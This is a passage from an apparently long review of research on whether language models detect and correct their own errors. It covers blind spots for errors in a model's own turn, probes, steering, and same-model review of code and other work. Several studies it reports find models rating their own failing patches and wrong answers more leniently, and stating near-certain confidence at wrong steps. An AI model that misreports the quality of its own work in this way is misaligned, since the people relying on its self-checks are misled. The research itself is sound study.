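*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) is a large test of this kind. A chat model receives a conversation as a series of turns, each marked as the user's or the model's. Tsui put the same wrong text in either the user's turn or the model's. In one version of an example, the user asks what 1 + 1 is and adds that the answer is 3, and the model corrects the user at some length. In the other version, the user only asks the question, and Tsui writes "The answer is 3" into the model's reply and lets the model continue. The model then stops without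 correcting the error.

The test has 286 trivial questions of this sort, 1,313 grade-school word problems in which GPT-4.1 planted a faulty step, and 448 harder mathematics problems with real mistakes by language models. A model succeeds if it reaches the right answer despite the error.

### The own-error blind spot

The own-error blind spot is the proportional loss in correction when an error stands in the model's own turn:

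blind spot = 1 − (share corrected in the model's turn) / (share corrected in the user's turn)

If a model corrects 28% of errors in its own turn and 80% of the same errors in the user's turn, the ratio is 0.35 and the blind spot is 65%. A blind spot of zero means the model corrects errors equally often in both turns. If a model corrects nothing in either turn, Tsui sets the blind spot to zero, since the failure can't be due to the turn.

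The average was 64.5% across 14 open models that answer without reasoning at length first. They corrected 50% of the trivial errors in their own turn and 91% in the user's. On the word problems, the rates were 18% and 88%. Individual models varied widely. Llama 4 Scout corrected 97.6% of the trivial errors in its own turn, while Qwen3-32B corrected 0.4%.

Tsui could test only a few closed models, because most don't allow an experimenter to write the start of the reply. The average blind spot was 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. Sonnet 4 clearly had the knowledge to correct the trivial errors, since it corrected 99.7% of them when the user made them, but it corrected only 42.7% when they appeared in its own turn.

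Reasoning models had a small or sometimes negative blind spot. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 recovered from 91.6% of word-problem errors when they appeared in its own turn and 88.9% when they appeared in the user's. The 64.5% figure therefore describes models that answer straight away and is a poor guide to models that reason first.

Because the blind spot is a ratio, it can rise while the gap shrinks. Claude 3.5 Haiku corrected 88% of the word-problem errors in the user's turn and 33% in its own, a gap of 56 percentage points and a blind spot of 63%. On the harder problems it corrected 38% and 8%, a gap of 30 points but a blind spot of 79%.

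The test also includes no correct answers, so it cannot measure how often a model flags a correct answer as wrong, and a model that reworks whatever a user proposes would have an advantage.

A more basic problem is that nobody asks the model to check anything. The model has to respond when a user states an answer, but it can reasonably stop when its own turn already contains one. The own-turn condition is therefore closer to monitoring during speech than to a self-check.

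### What happens when the experimenter asks for a check

In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) planted a false claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, in a model's working notes and kept 30 tasks on which the model had left it uncorrected. They then explicitly told the model to check its reasoning and name anything wrong. In the comparison conditions, they also added an identical copy of the claim, presented as a message from the user, the output of a calculator or an entry in the system's memory.

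In ten of the 12 combinations of model and task tested, at least one outside label made the model significantly more likely to identify the claim as wrong, and the best label raised the rate by 23 to 93 percentage points. Llama 3.3 70B identified none of the arithmetic errors in its own notes but 87% of those in the memory entry.

A second copy might help only by drawing attention to the claim. Chen and colleagues tested this by repeating the claim inside the model's own notes, which raised the detection rate by only 7 points. They also tried setting the copy apart without giving it a source. Qwen2.5 72B named 17% of the errors with no copy, 33% to 40% when brackets or a neutral tag surrounded the copy, and 70% when the copy was in the memory entry. So some of the gain came from making the claim stand out, and a larger part came from the role in which the copy appeared. Warning the model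 that its earlier thoughts might contain errors lowered its rate to 3%.

The models often worked out the right final answer without mentioning the false claim. When Chen and colleagues scored only final answers, the labels made no significant difference. In Tsui's results, by contrast, final answers differed a great deal between turns. The request to check probably explains the difference, because a model asked to check its reasoning tends to solve the problem again, whoever made the error. The label then mainly affects whether the model reports the error, which matters to anyone who relies on the report.

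Models that already caught most of their own errors had little to gain from relabelling. The reasoning model gpt-oss-20B named 77% of the errors in its own notes, and no label raised that share significantly. Chen and colleagues relabelled only false claims, so their experiment doesn't test whether attributing a claim to an outside source also makes models reject true ones.

### A direction for conversational roles

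Tsui also looked for the difference between the two turns inside two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. The method resembles the steering that produced aphasic language in undamaged models:

1. Run each planted error through the model in both turns, and record the internal activity at the error's last token.
2. Subtract the activity for the user's turn from the activity for the model's turn, and average the differences over all the errors. Tsui calls the result the conversational-role direction.
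3. Put an error in the model's own turn, and subtract a multiple of this direction from the activity at that same token, in one layer of the network. This shifts the activity towards what it would have been if the user had made the error.

If the direction affects error correction, subtracting it should make the model start correcting errors in its own turn, even though the text hasn't changed. The table shows the share of errors corrected when three times the direction is subtracted and, as a control, when a random direction of the same size is subtracted.

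| Model and problems | Own turn | Own turn, role direction | Own turn, random direction | User's turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, trivial | 13.6% | 48.6% | 0.0% | 79.7% |
| Llama, word problems | 1.9% | 25.8% | 1.9% | 65.2% |
| Llama, harder problems | 2.0% | 13.4% | 2.2% | 18.1% |
| Qwen, trivial | 55.9% | 63.3% | 59.8% | 68.2% |
| Qwen, word problems | 19.0% | 31.4% | 19.1% | 89.5% |
| Qwen, harder problems | 14.1% | 20.5% | 14.3% | 57.6% |

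Steering with the role direction worked significantly better than steering with a random one in every row except Qwen's trivial questions. Tsui computed the role direction from the word problems alone, but it also worked on other questions, so it isn't tied to one kind. This is good evidence that the turn itself suppresses some corrections in these two small models. But steering closed only part of the gap, and Qwen's result on word problems was still 58 points below its result with the user's turn.

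It is less clear what the direction represents. An error in the user's turn comes from someone else, but it also comes just before the model replies to a new message, and Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate the two. With stronger steering, Llama sometimes wrote the marker that opens a model's turn before it corrected the error, as though a user's message had just ended. The direction may therefore represent whether a reply is due more than who made the error.

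In *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, Petrova and Vejsiu (2026) propose a mathematical explanation. They assume that an error acts as a small disturbance in the network's activity, which each step of writing passes on to the next. A matrix describes how each step changes the disturbance, and the product of these matrices describes the change over the whole passage. The product's spectral radius, the size of its largest eigenvalue, gives the long-run growth of the disturbance. If it is at least 1, the disturbance persists and the model supposedly can't notice the error; otherwise, the disturbance fades and the model can correct itself.

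The explanation also assumes that an error from outside does not grow in this way, because it enters as fixed text. But in Tsui's experiment the experimenter wrote the errors, so they were fixed text in both turns, and the assumed difference is missing from the result the theory is meant to explain. It is not obvious, either, why a disturbance that persists should be harder to notice than one that fades. The conversational-role direction is better evidence, since changing it changed what the models did.

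### Errors that the models made themselves

All the results so far come from errors that someone else put into the model's text. Tsui also collected natural errors from three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and showed each model its own errors as if a user had made them. The models reached the right answer in only 4.3% to 10.8% of cases, depending on the model and the collection of problems.

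The blind-spot formula isn't useful here because Tsui selected errors that the models had left uncorrected. The share corrected in their own turn was therefore zero, and the formula would give 100% for any model that caught even one error in text presented as someone else's.

Llama 3.1 8B recovered from 65% of the planted word-problem errors in the user's turn, but from only 10% of its natural errors in one collection of mathematics problems. Some of those problems were at competition level, but leaving out the two hardest sets raises the 10% figure only to 12%.

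Missing knowledge may explain many of the other 89% to 96%. A planted error usually spoils a problem that the model could have solved, whereas a natural error often occurs because the model couldn't solve the problem. In that case, it will accept the same wrong formula from a user. Because Tsui counted only correct final answers, the remainder can also include errors that the model detected but couldn't correct, just as GF noticed wrong words that she couldn't fix.

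Tsui reasonably treats the 4% to 11% as a lower bound on the errors that a model had the knowledge to catch. But it is not a lower bound on the effect of the label, because a model that responds to a user's solution also gets a second attempt at the problem. As in Li's experiment, a second attempt can succeed even if the model never recognises the first error. A fair control would give the model another attempt while leaving the error in its own turn.

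*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence that a lack of knowledge is often the problem. Six fairly small models that accept images and text answered questions about medical images. Each model then judged wrong answers from all six, in a fresh conversation that didn't identify which model had written them. If the only problem were that text is labeled as the model's own, each model should have treated its own errors the same way as the other models' errors.

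All six models were more likely to accept their own wrong answers than those of other models. Jin and colleagues adjusted for differences in how readily the models accept any answer and in how plausible their errors are, and the odds ratios still ranged from 2.32 to 8.53. If a model accepts half of the other models' wrong answers, an odds ratio of 2.32 means that it accepts 70% of its own, and 8.53 means that it accepts 90%.

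The models might have recognised their own wording, but a simpler explanation is that they misread an image in the same way each time, which hiding the author can't prevent. When Jin and colleagues had a model answer the question again without seeing its first answer, it made the same error or a compatible one in 79% of cases.

A different model may not be an independent checker either. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025), which paired models that solved problems with models that checked the solutions, reports that checkers tended to accept wrong solutions from themselves and from models of the same family. The more alike two models' solutions were, the more often one accepted the other's errors. It helps to use a checker that makes different mistakes from the solver, and attributing the same answer to someone else doesn't provide one.

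### Rating code inside and outside the conversation

A proper test of whether models are worse at catching errors in their own text needs natural errors, a change in how the text is presented, and correct answers as well as wrong ones. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to such a test. Models wrote patches for real software bugs and rated how likely each patch was to be correct. Each software project's own tests then showed which patches worked.

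The model rated its patch in the same response in which it wrote the patch, in a later turn of the conversation, or in a fresh context where the patch appeared in a user's message. The AUROC was 0.99 in the fresh context, 0.92 in the later turn, and 0.89 in the same response. This means that the model rated a failing patch above a working one in about 1 of every 100 pairs in the fresh context and about 11 of every 100 in the same response.

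The model became worse at telling failing patches from working ones, not just more lenient. It raised its ratings of failing patches more than its ratings of working ones, so the two groups moved closer together. Its high score in the fresh context also shows that it could recognise nearly all of its bad patches. These are the kind of errors the second prediction describes.

The conversational format alone doesn't account for the drop. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches in the same two formats, the AUROC stayed at 0.99. This comparison changed both the rater and the author, but Khullar and colleagues also compared many pairs of models and found that ratings rose most when a model judged its own code.

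Telling a model who wrote a patch had little effect on its risk ratings. Khullar and colleagues had the model rate insecure patches in a fresh context, after telling it that it had written the patch, that another model had, or nothing about the author. The average ratings were typically within half a point of each other on a ten-point scale. So a developer who adds "another model wrote this" to a request for review probably won't gain much. Asking for the review in a new conversation, rather than the one where the model produced the work, is more promising.

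Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, tested that remedy on a broader range of work. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces (code, technical documents and presentation scripts), and five errors were then planted in each, 150 in all. The same model reviewed the pieces under four conditions: in the session that had produced the piece, a second time in that session, in a fresh session that contained only the finished piece, and in a fresh session that also contained the original instructions.

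Song scored the reviews with F1, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of a review's complaints that match a planted error, and recall is the detection rate. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so it is high only when both are high. If a review finds a quarter of the planted errors and half of its complaints match one, its F1 is 33%.

| Review | Precision | Recall | F1 |
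|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session, finished piece only | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| Same session, one review | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| Fresh session, with original instructions | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| Same session, second review | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |

Song revised these results after first reporting that the fresh session beat all three alternatives. He re-examined the records and found that 92% of the complaints in one run of the single same-session review appeared word for word in the script that had created the result files. He couldn't confirm that the model had written those complaints, so he left that run out. Only the fresh session's advantage over a second review in the same session was still significant (*p* = 0.004). The difference between the fresh session and a single same-session review was no longer significant (*p* = 0.26).

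Even the remaining result is weak. In the third run, the fresh session and the second review scored almost the same, 23.7% and 23.9%, and the two kinds of review differed in the language used. The results support starting a new session over asking the same session to look again, but they don't establish that a fresh session works better than one ordinary review.

This doesn't contradict the results on code. The reviewing model had written the pieces but not the errors planted in them. If models are lenient mainly toward their own choices, planted errors would hide much of the benefit of a fresh session. Planting errors also distorts the precision figures, because flagging one of Claude's real mistakes would count as a false alarm.

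### Live speech and recordings

These experiments resemble the studies in which patients judged their own speech while talking or from a recording. A model that rates its patch in the same response is roughly like a patient judging speech while talking. Reading the patch in a fresh context is like hearing the recording later, and reading another model's patch is like hearing the examiner speak.

The code ratings match the case Shuren and colleagues described, of a man who detected his errors only in a recording. In the medical-image results, the models still favoured their own errors in a fresh conversation, which is more like Maher's patient, who did worse on his own recording than on the examiner's.

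The limited capacity that Shuren and colleagues blamed for patients' unnoticed errors can't explain why a model's AUROC was still 0.92 rather than 0.99 when it rated its patch in a later turn. By then, the model had finished writing the patch and only had to check it. A fresh context also differs from a recording because it removes the whole earlier conversation, whereas a patient who hears a recording may still remember what he meant to say.

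The experiments on models also suggest that the examiner's errors in Maher's study may have been easier to hear because the examiner presumably made them on purpose, while the patient's were natural. A fairer comparison would use recordings of another person with jargon aphasia making the same kinds of error.

### Planted errors as test material

Planting errors lets experimenters make as many as they like and know where each one is and what the right answer should be. But planted errors usually conflict with what the model would have written, unlike the errors it makes itself.

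The difference remains even when the two kinds of error look the same. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) trained three very small models to spot planted mistakes in four-digit multiplication and 4 × 4 Sudoku. They then stopped a worked solution just after its first error and let the trained model continue. Some of the errors were planted, and the others were natural errors from a version of the same model trained only on correct solutions.

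Qwen2.5 recognised 94% of the planted Sudoku errors and 8% of the natural ones. On multiplication, Gemma 3 recognised 83% of the planted errors and 20% of the natural ones. The most favourable case was Qwen2.5 on multiplication. It recognised 100% of the planted errors and 78% of the natural ones, but it corrected 99% of the planted errors and only 40% of the natural ones.

Wu and colleagues tested whether the planted errors in multiplication were unlike the natural ones. They took 100 natural errors from each model and generated 10,000 planted versions of each faulty step. For 95% to 99% of the natural errors, at least one planted version matched digit for digit. They conclude that the context of an error matters, since the planted errors fell at random places while the natural ones fell where the model tends to go wrong. When a model recognised an error but failed to correct it, it almost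 always wrote the same wrong step again.

Natural errors can be harder to find than inserted ones in other people's work too. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) tested AI systems that review scientific papers, and all of them did worse on real mistakes than on contradictions that a language model had inserted. Unlike an inserted contradiction, a real mistake may not conflict with anything else in the paper. The inserted text may also have been easier to spot because it sounded unnatural.

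A test on planted errors can therefore make a self-check look much better than it is. Suppose a developer finds that a check catches 65% of planted errors and rejects 5% of correct answers. If 200 of 1,000 answers are wrong, the developer will expect 70 errors among the 830 approved answers, or 8.4%. But if the check catches only 10% of natural errors, there will be 180 errors among 940 approved answers, or 19.1%, the same as for the weak check in the earlier example.

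Realistic errors alone do not prevent this. Tsui's hardest set contains real mistakes, but other models made them, and Claude Sonnet 4 corrected 88% of them when they appeared in the user's turn. To measure how well a model checks itself, a developer has to collect that model's own wrong answers, mix them with its correct ones, and run the check in the kind of conversation in which people will use it.

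## Whether models hold a sign of error that their stated confidence misses

KC, the retired solicitor, often hesitated before his neologisms but seldom corrected one. A language model might similarly approve an answer even though something measurable in how it produced that answer marks it as doubtful.

Researchers have looked for signs of error in several places, of which token probability is the most direct. At each point in its answer, a model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and researchers usually average the logarithms of the probabilities of the tokens it wrote. If those probabilities are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the average is −0.34, the same as if each token had a probability of 0.71. Researchers also use stated confidence, which is the number or phrase a model gives when someone asks how sure it is. They can also ask the same question several times, with some randomness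 in the model's choice of words, and check whether the answers disagree.

The remaining place to look for a sign of error is inside the network. A probe is a small classifier that an experimenter trains to estimate something, such as whether an answer is right, from a model's internal activations. Most of the probes below multiply each activation by a weight, add up the results and convert the total into a probability. The experimenter supplies the labels for training, so a successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it.

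### First-order and second-order confidence

Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, borrow a distinction from research on how brains make decisions. On a first-order account, the signal that selects an answer also determines the confidence in it. On a second-order account, a partly separate process evaluates the answer once it exists. They compare this to the difference between recall and recognition, since someone who can't recall a country's capital may still recognise that a suggested city is wrong.

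They go too far in arguing that a first-order system cannot detect its own errors because the answer it chose is by definition the one it rated highest. An answer with a probability of 0.3 is probably wrong even if every alternative has less, and a system could reject it for that reason. The conflict model detects errors in much this way, by flagging words chosen by a small margin. But a first-order system can't conclude that some other answer was better than the one it ranked first. It is therefore more useful to ask whether a model's judgment of its answer follows its token probabilities or something else.

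### A verdict formed before anyone asks for it

The experiment had three stages:

1. Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, answered 7,227 trivia questions in a few words, without reasoning. It also chose one of ten confidence labels, from "No chance" to "Almost certain".
2. In a new prompt, the model received the question and its own answer, and replied Y or N to whether the answer was correct.
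3. The model then received its verdict as well, and gave what it believed to be the correct answer.

Gemma always wrote its most probable token, so a better second answer could not come from chance in sampling. Its accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2%. The check approved 98% of the correct answers but also 68% of the wrong ones, so about 18% of the approved answers were wrong, compared with 24.5% of all answers.

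Gemma changed 97% of the wrong answers it had rejected and 27% of those it had approved. Only about a third of the changed answers were right in each group, so rejecting an answer first hardly affected whether the revision worked.

Kumaran and colleagues then trained probes on the activations at the line break just after the answer in the checking prompt. In this kind of model, a token's activations don't depend on later text, so those at the line break can't reflect the instruction to check, which comes afterwards.

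The probe predicted Gemma's verdict with an AUROC of 0.99, compared with 0.67 for token probability alone and 0.83 for token probability combined with stated confidence. The differences were larger when the task was to predict which wrong answers Gemma would reject. Token probability was no better than chance (0.48), stated confidence was fairly good (0.74) and the probe was very good (0.96). So the verdict depended on more than token probabilities, and it was largely settled before the model reached the request for it.

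The probe's score had a correlation of 0.91 with the strength of Gemma's verdict but only 0.46 with whether the answer was correct. Token probability, the simplest of the four signs, was only weakly related to the verdict, yet it separated correct answers from wrong ones slightly better than stated confidence did, with an AUROC of 0.76 against 0.74. Gemma therefore had a sign of error that its self-check mostly didn't reflect. A check that combined token probability with the model's verdict might catch more errors than the verdict alone.

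Among 856 wrong answers that Gemma changed, the probe was also slightly better than chance (0.61) at predicting which changes would succeed. Gemma's stated confidence and the strength of its verdict could not predict this. The probe did far better (0.86) on a task in which Gemma labelled the relation between two sentences. But the researchers used only items whose correct label was "neutral", so the probe just had to predict whether Gemma would switch to that label.

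### Changing the activations

To test whether the model uses the signal at the line break, Kumaran and colleagues replaced the answer in the checking prompt with an average of many answers. Gemma could then barely tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Its *d*′, which is zero when a model approves right and wrong answers equally often, fell from 1.17 to 0.09. They then restored the original activations at one token in one layer. Restoring the line break raised *d*′ to 0.89, recovering about three-quarters of the loss. Restoring the next token had no effect, although a probe could detect the verdict there too.

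When the researchers blanked out only the line break, *d*′ hardly changed. Blanking the last token of the answer destroyed the ability to detect errors in the early and middle layers, and in some middle layers blanking both tokens did more damage than blanking the answer token alone. So although the line break is sufficient for much of the check, it isn't necessary, apparently because the answer's last token carries some of the same information.

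An experiment in an earlier paper makes it less likely that restoring the line break only gave the model back its answer for later layers to evaluate. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) copied the line-break activations from a question that Gemma had answered with low confidence into one that it had answered with high confidence. The stated confidence fell, and it rose when they copied in the other direction. Swaps between questions with similar confidence had less effect, so the activations contained an evaluation as well as the answer.

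The same paper has the most direct evidence on whether the evaluation comes from producing the answer. The model chooses the answer's first word using its activations at the token just before the answer, so any competition between candidates for that word is present there. Changing those activations had no effect on stated confidence. But stated confidence changed when Kumaran and colleagues stopped the line break from drawing on the answer's tokens. Gemma seems to judge an answer by reading it back, which is closer to Roelofs's account of monitoring than to Nozari's. The likeness is loose, since the same weights write and read the answer.

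### Confidence that stays above 95%

Earlier work gave mixed evidence on whether models could monitor their reasoning. Kadavath and colleagues reported in 2022 that models could judge their answers to factual questions with rough accuracy. Tyen and colleagues found in 2024 that models could not locate errors in reasoning but could correct them when told where they were. In *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor In Situ*, Theron (2026) tested whether both of Tyen and colleagues' findings hold while models are still writing.

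Four open models with 7 to 15 billion parameters made 15,200 attempts at mathematics problems. After every step, they had to give one percentage for their confidence in that step and another for their confidence that everything so far was right. Theron kept the problems that a model solved in 15% to 85% of its attempts. Another model, Claude Opus 5.5, located the first wrong step in each solution without seeing the percentages. It found the exact step in 85 of 100 test cases and agreed with Theron's reading in 28 of 30.

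At the first wrong step in 2,017 solutions with errors, average stated confidence that the work was correct ranged from 95.1% for Qwen2.5 7B to 99.9% for Phi-4, barely lower than in solutions without errors. Confidence fell by ten points or more at 8.7% of Llama 3.1 8B's errors and at no more than 1.6% of any other model's. The AUROC for distinguishing correct steps from incorrect ones at the same point in a solution was between 0.500 and 0.561, so stated confidence was almost useless as a warning of errors.

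The models also failed to account for how uncertainty accumulates across steps. If each of five steps has a 95% chance of being right, given that the earlier ones are right, the chance that all five are right is about 77%. The models' stated confidence in all the steps together mostly just repeated their confidence in the latest one.

Yet the models responded to doubt when someone else supplied it. Theron cut solutions off after either the first wrong step or a correct step, replaced both percentages with either 95% or 10%, and let the model continue. The table shows how often the model then reached the right answer.

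| Model | Wrong step, 95% tag | Wrong step, 10% tag | Correct step, 95% tag | Correct step, 10% tag | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 21.2% | 27.5% | 92.6% | 89.1% | 35.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.6% | 20.8% | 81.8% | 68.8% | 56.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 4.7% | 8.4% | 69.7% | 62.1% | 67.3% |
| Phi-4 | 2.0% | 24.5% | 93.8% | 75.7% | 44.6% |

The low-confidence tag raised the correction rate by 3.7 to 22.5 percentage points, but it also made the models abandon correct work. When Theron added an instruction to re-examine earlier steps whenever confidence was below 50%, the correction rate rose as high as 38.5%. Under the same instruction, low-confidence tags on correct steps cut Llama's success rate from 76.2% to 53.4%.

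The break-even column gives the share of warnings that must be right for the low tag to do more good than harm. If the tag gains *g* points on wrong steps and loses *l* points on correct ones, this share is *l* / (*g* + *l*). For Llama without the instruction, it is 13.0 / (10.2 + 13.0), or 56%. A real monitor would need a higher share of correct warnings, because it could also raise a false alarm at any step before the error.

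Theron concludes that self-correction fails because models don't detect errors, rather than because they can't repair them. The claim about detection is well supported for confidence stated in this way. But repair was weak too. Even when a message named the faulty step, only 13% to 43% of continuations reached a right answer, on problems that each model had solved at least once. Tyen's finding therefore needs qualifying for these models.

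The doubts that models express unprompted have similar limits. In *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) inserted phrases such as "Wait, is that correct?" into failed solutions and recovered about 15% of them. Reasoning models often write such phrases on their own. When they did so without any visible contradiction, their reasoning was wrong only 24.4% of the time on average, which is below seven of the eight break-even points that Theron calculated with and without the instruction. The comparison is rough, because a model trained to double-check may lose less by doing so. Kim, Luo and colleagues also argue that a noisy warning is better than none when a wrong solution looks coherent.

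### Why the two results differ

Gemma's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.74 on trivia, while the percentages in Theron's experiment were close to chance. Differences between the models can't fully explain this gap, because both research groups tested Qwen2.5 7B, which detected errors reasonably well on trivia (a *d*′ of 1.63) and hardly at all in mathematics.

Mathematics isn't the whole explanation either. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) measured several signals on completed solutions to mathematics problems. For Qwen2.5 3B, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.67, token probability 0.68, the true-or-false score 0.72 and a probe 0.95. The probe scored lower on two of the models that Theron tested, Qwen2.5 7B (0.74) and Llama 3.1 8B (0.81), but still far above chance.

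The choice of questions probably explains part of the gap. A signal can have a high AUROC because it identifies hard questions, even if it doesn't detect particular mistakes. Theron left out the problems that a model nearly always or nearly never solved, which removed much of this advantage, while Kumaran and colleagues kept all their trivia questions.

Yuan and colleagues compared right and wrong attempts at the same problem. For Qwen2.5 3B, the average probe scores differed by 0.55 standard deviations. If the scores are roughly bell-shaped, this gives an AUROC of about 0.65, far below 0.95. For Qwen2.5 14B, the difference was only 0.13 standard deviations. A probe also reached 0.79 from the first step of a solution alone. Yuan and colleagues interpret this as early awareness of error, but a prediction that the problem will be hard would produce the same result.

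Kumaran and colleagues checked whether Gemma's verdict was more than an estimate of difficulty. The direction in the activations that predicted the verdict was almost perpendicular to the one that predicted how reliably Gemma could answer the question. This shows that the verdict and the difficulty estimate differ, but not how well the verdict would separate right from wrong answers to the same question.

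Timing may matter as well. Gemma judged a finished answer in a new prompt, whereas Theron's models rated each step as they wrote it. In the code experiment by Khullar and colleagues, judging in the same response lowered the AUROC by 0.10, which still left it well above chance. Giving Theron's models the same faulty solutions in a separate check would show how much timing contributes, but he acknowledges that he did not do this.

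The answer format is the other likely cause. If a model writes 100% after nearly every step, its AUROC has to be close to 0.5 whatever its activations contain, and Phi-4 did almost exactly this. Gemma chose among labelled categories and used both ends of the scale. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk, 2026) reports that small models that had to give their confidence in a fixed format used only two values, and their answers were wrong about equally often at each. Theron did not measure token probabilities at the wrong steps, so his experiment shows that one kind of report fails, but not whether the models held a better signal.

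### Whether a probe reads truth or the model's opinion

A probe trained to recognise a model's correct answers could instead learn to recognise the answers the model approves of, because models usually approve their correct answers and, at least sometimes, reject their wrong ones. A high AUROC therefore doesn't by itself show that the model holds a sign of error that its own judgement misses. Correctness and approval can be separated only where the model's judgement is mistaken.

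Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, collected such cases from four models with up to 14 billion parameters. Each model answered mathematics questions and questions about film actors eight times. Lu chose one right and one wrong answer to the same question, then asked the model whether it believed each answer. He kept the pairs on which both judgements were confident. This gave four groups:

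| | Model approves | Model rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | A | B |
| Wrong answer | C | D |

A probe that tracks truth should score the correct answers in B above the wrong answers in C, and a probe that tracks the model's opinion should do the reverse. Suppose the average scores are 10 for A, 4 for B, 8 for C and 2 for D. The probe separates the ordinary cases, A and D, very well, but it scores C twice as high as B.

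Lu found this pattern in real models. He subtracted the average activation for wrong answers from the average for correct ones, using no information about the model's opinions, and applied the result to the other subject. Although this measure was built to find correct answers, it ranked C, the wrong answers that the model believed, above B in all eight combinations of model and subject, with AUROCs from 0.57 to 0.87.

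He then tried to separate the two influences. If μ is the average activation of each group, the direction for opinion is [(μ_A − μ_B) + (μ_C − μ_D)] / 2, and the direction for truth is [(μ_A − μ_C) + (μ_B − μ_D)] / 2. In the example above, these are 6 and 2. The opinion direction predicted the model's judgements on the other subject in every case (0.57 to 0.93). The truth direction ranked correct answers below wrong ones in every case (0.17 to 0.44), so even the measure meant to isolate truth followed the model's opinion.

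In these unusual cases, a model confidently misjudged an answer to a question it sometimes answered correctly and sometimes incorrectly, and Lu makes no claim about how common they are. He also tested only simple averages. A probe trained on a particular subject may find more, as some evidence below suggests. But his result fits Kumaran's experiment, where the probe score correlated much more strongly with Gemma's verdict than with the truth. It also means that a probe may fail where it would be most useful to a self-check, on wrong answers that the model confidently judges correct.

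A probe can also detect an error without predicting its consequences. Goel and colleagues inserted wrong intermediate results into chains of arithmetic. Their probes detected the corrupted chains with an AUROC above 0.98 but were close to chance at predicting whether the final answer would be wrong. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) reports that a probe trained on final answers was more likely to miss failures caused by gaps in a model's capability than near misses.

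A model may be able to detect that its answer is probably wrong without being able to find a better one. Yuan and colleagues used their probe to try to improve the answers of two Qwen models. Pushing the activations away from the "error" direction raised accuracy by at most four percentage points. Choosing whichever of 12 attempts had the lowest error score gave the 3B model 62% accuracy, compared with 75% for taking the most common answer. Asking the model to revise the solutions that were actually wrong raised accuracy by one point. They conclude that the signal is "diagnostic, not causal", which seems to contradict Kumaran and colleagues. But a signal can cause a model to reject an answer without helping it find the right one, much as therapy improved CM's judgements but not his naming. Whether training can teach a model to use the signal better is a separate question.

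### Errors that repeat themselves

One can also look for errors by asking a model the same question several times, which requires neither its stated confidence nor access to its activations. SelfCheckGPT, which Manakul and colleagues introduced in 2023, compares an answer with other answers from the same model and treats contradictions as a sign that the model made something up. The idea is that a model with the relevant knowledge will keep giving the same facts, while one without it will make up something different each time.

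Semantic entropy develops this idea by comparing meanings, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as the same answer. Two answers belong to the same group if each implies the other. If *p*ᵢ is the share of answers in group *i*, the entropy is −Σ*p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ. Ten answers with one meaning have an entropy of 0. If five share one meaning, three another and two a third, the entropy is 1.03, and if all ten differ it is 2.30. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the method catches confabulations, which are a subset of false outputs, and that later researchers trained probes to estimate the same quantity with less computation. The original version needs several answers to every question, which *When Answers Stray from Questions* (2026) treats as a drawback of both methods.

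Both remain standard points of comparison, as in *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026), but newer methods often beat them. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) reports that a different entropy measure is more robust. *BEACON* (2026) combines 31 measurements and reaches an AUROC of 0.825 on its own benchmark, where semantic entropy gets 0.595 and an approximation of SelfCheckGPT gets 0.579. Researchers who propose a method have little reason to tune the methods they compare it with, so the size of that gap is uncertain. Semantic entropy has scored much higher on other tests, and its performance depends heavily on which errors a test contains.

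Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, separated errors by whether the model repeated them. They asked each question 15 more times with moderate randomness and called an error self-consistent if all the answers meant the same thing. The table gives the range of AUROCs across four models and two sets of factual questions.

| Signal | Errors that varied | Errors repeated every time |
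|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| True-or-false score | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probe | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| Probe with a second model | 0.89–0.98 | 0.81–0.93 |

Semantic entropy went from one of the best signals to the worst because it treats repetition as evidence of truth. An error that a model repeats every time has an entropy of 0, the lowest possible value, so no correct answer can be rated safer. If 60% of the correct answers also have an entropy of 0 and the other 40% vary a little, the error ties with the 60% and is rated safer than the 40%. A tie counts as half, so the AUROC is 0.3, which is worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (Ganesh and Shokri, 2026) concludes more generally that detection methods detect consistency, not correctness.

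The probes kept some ability to find repeated errors and did better on them than the models' own true-or-false judgements, which is a reason not to read Lu's result as proof that activations contain nothing beyond a model's opinion. But their performance dropped, and dropped further when Tan and colleagues trained a probe on one set of questions and tested it on the other.

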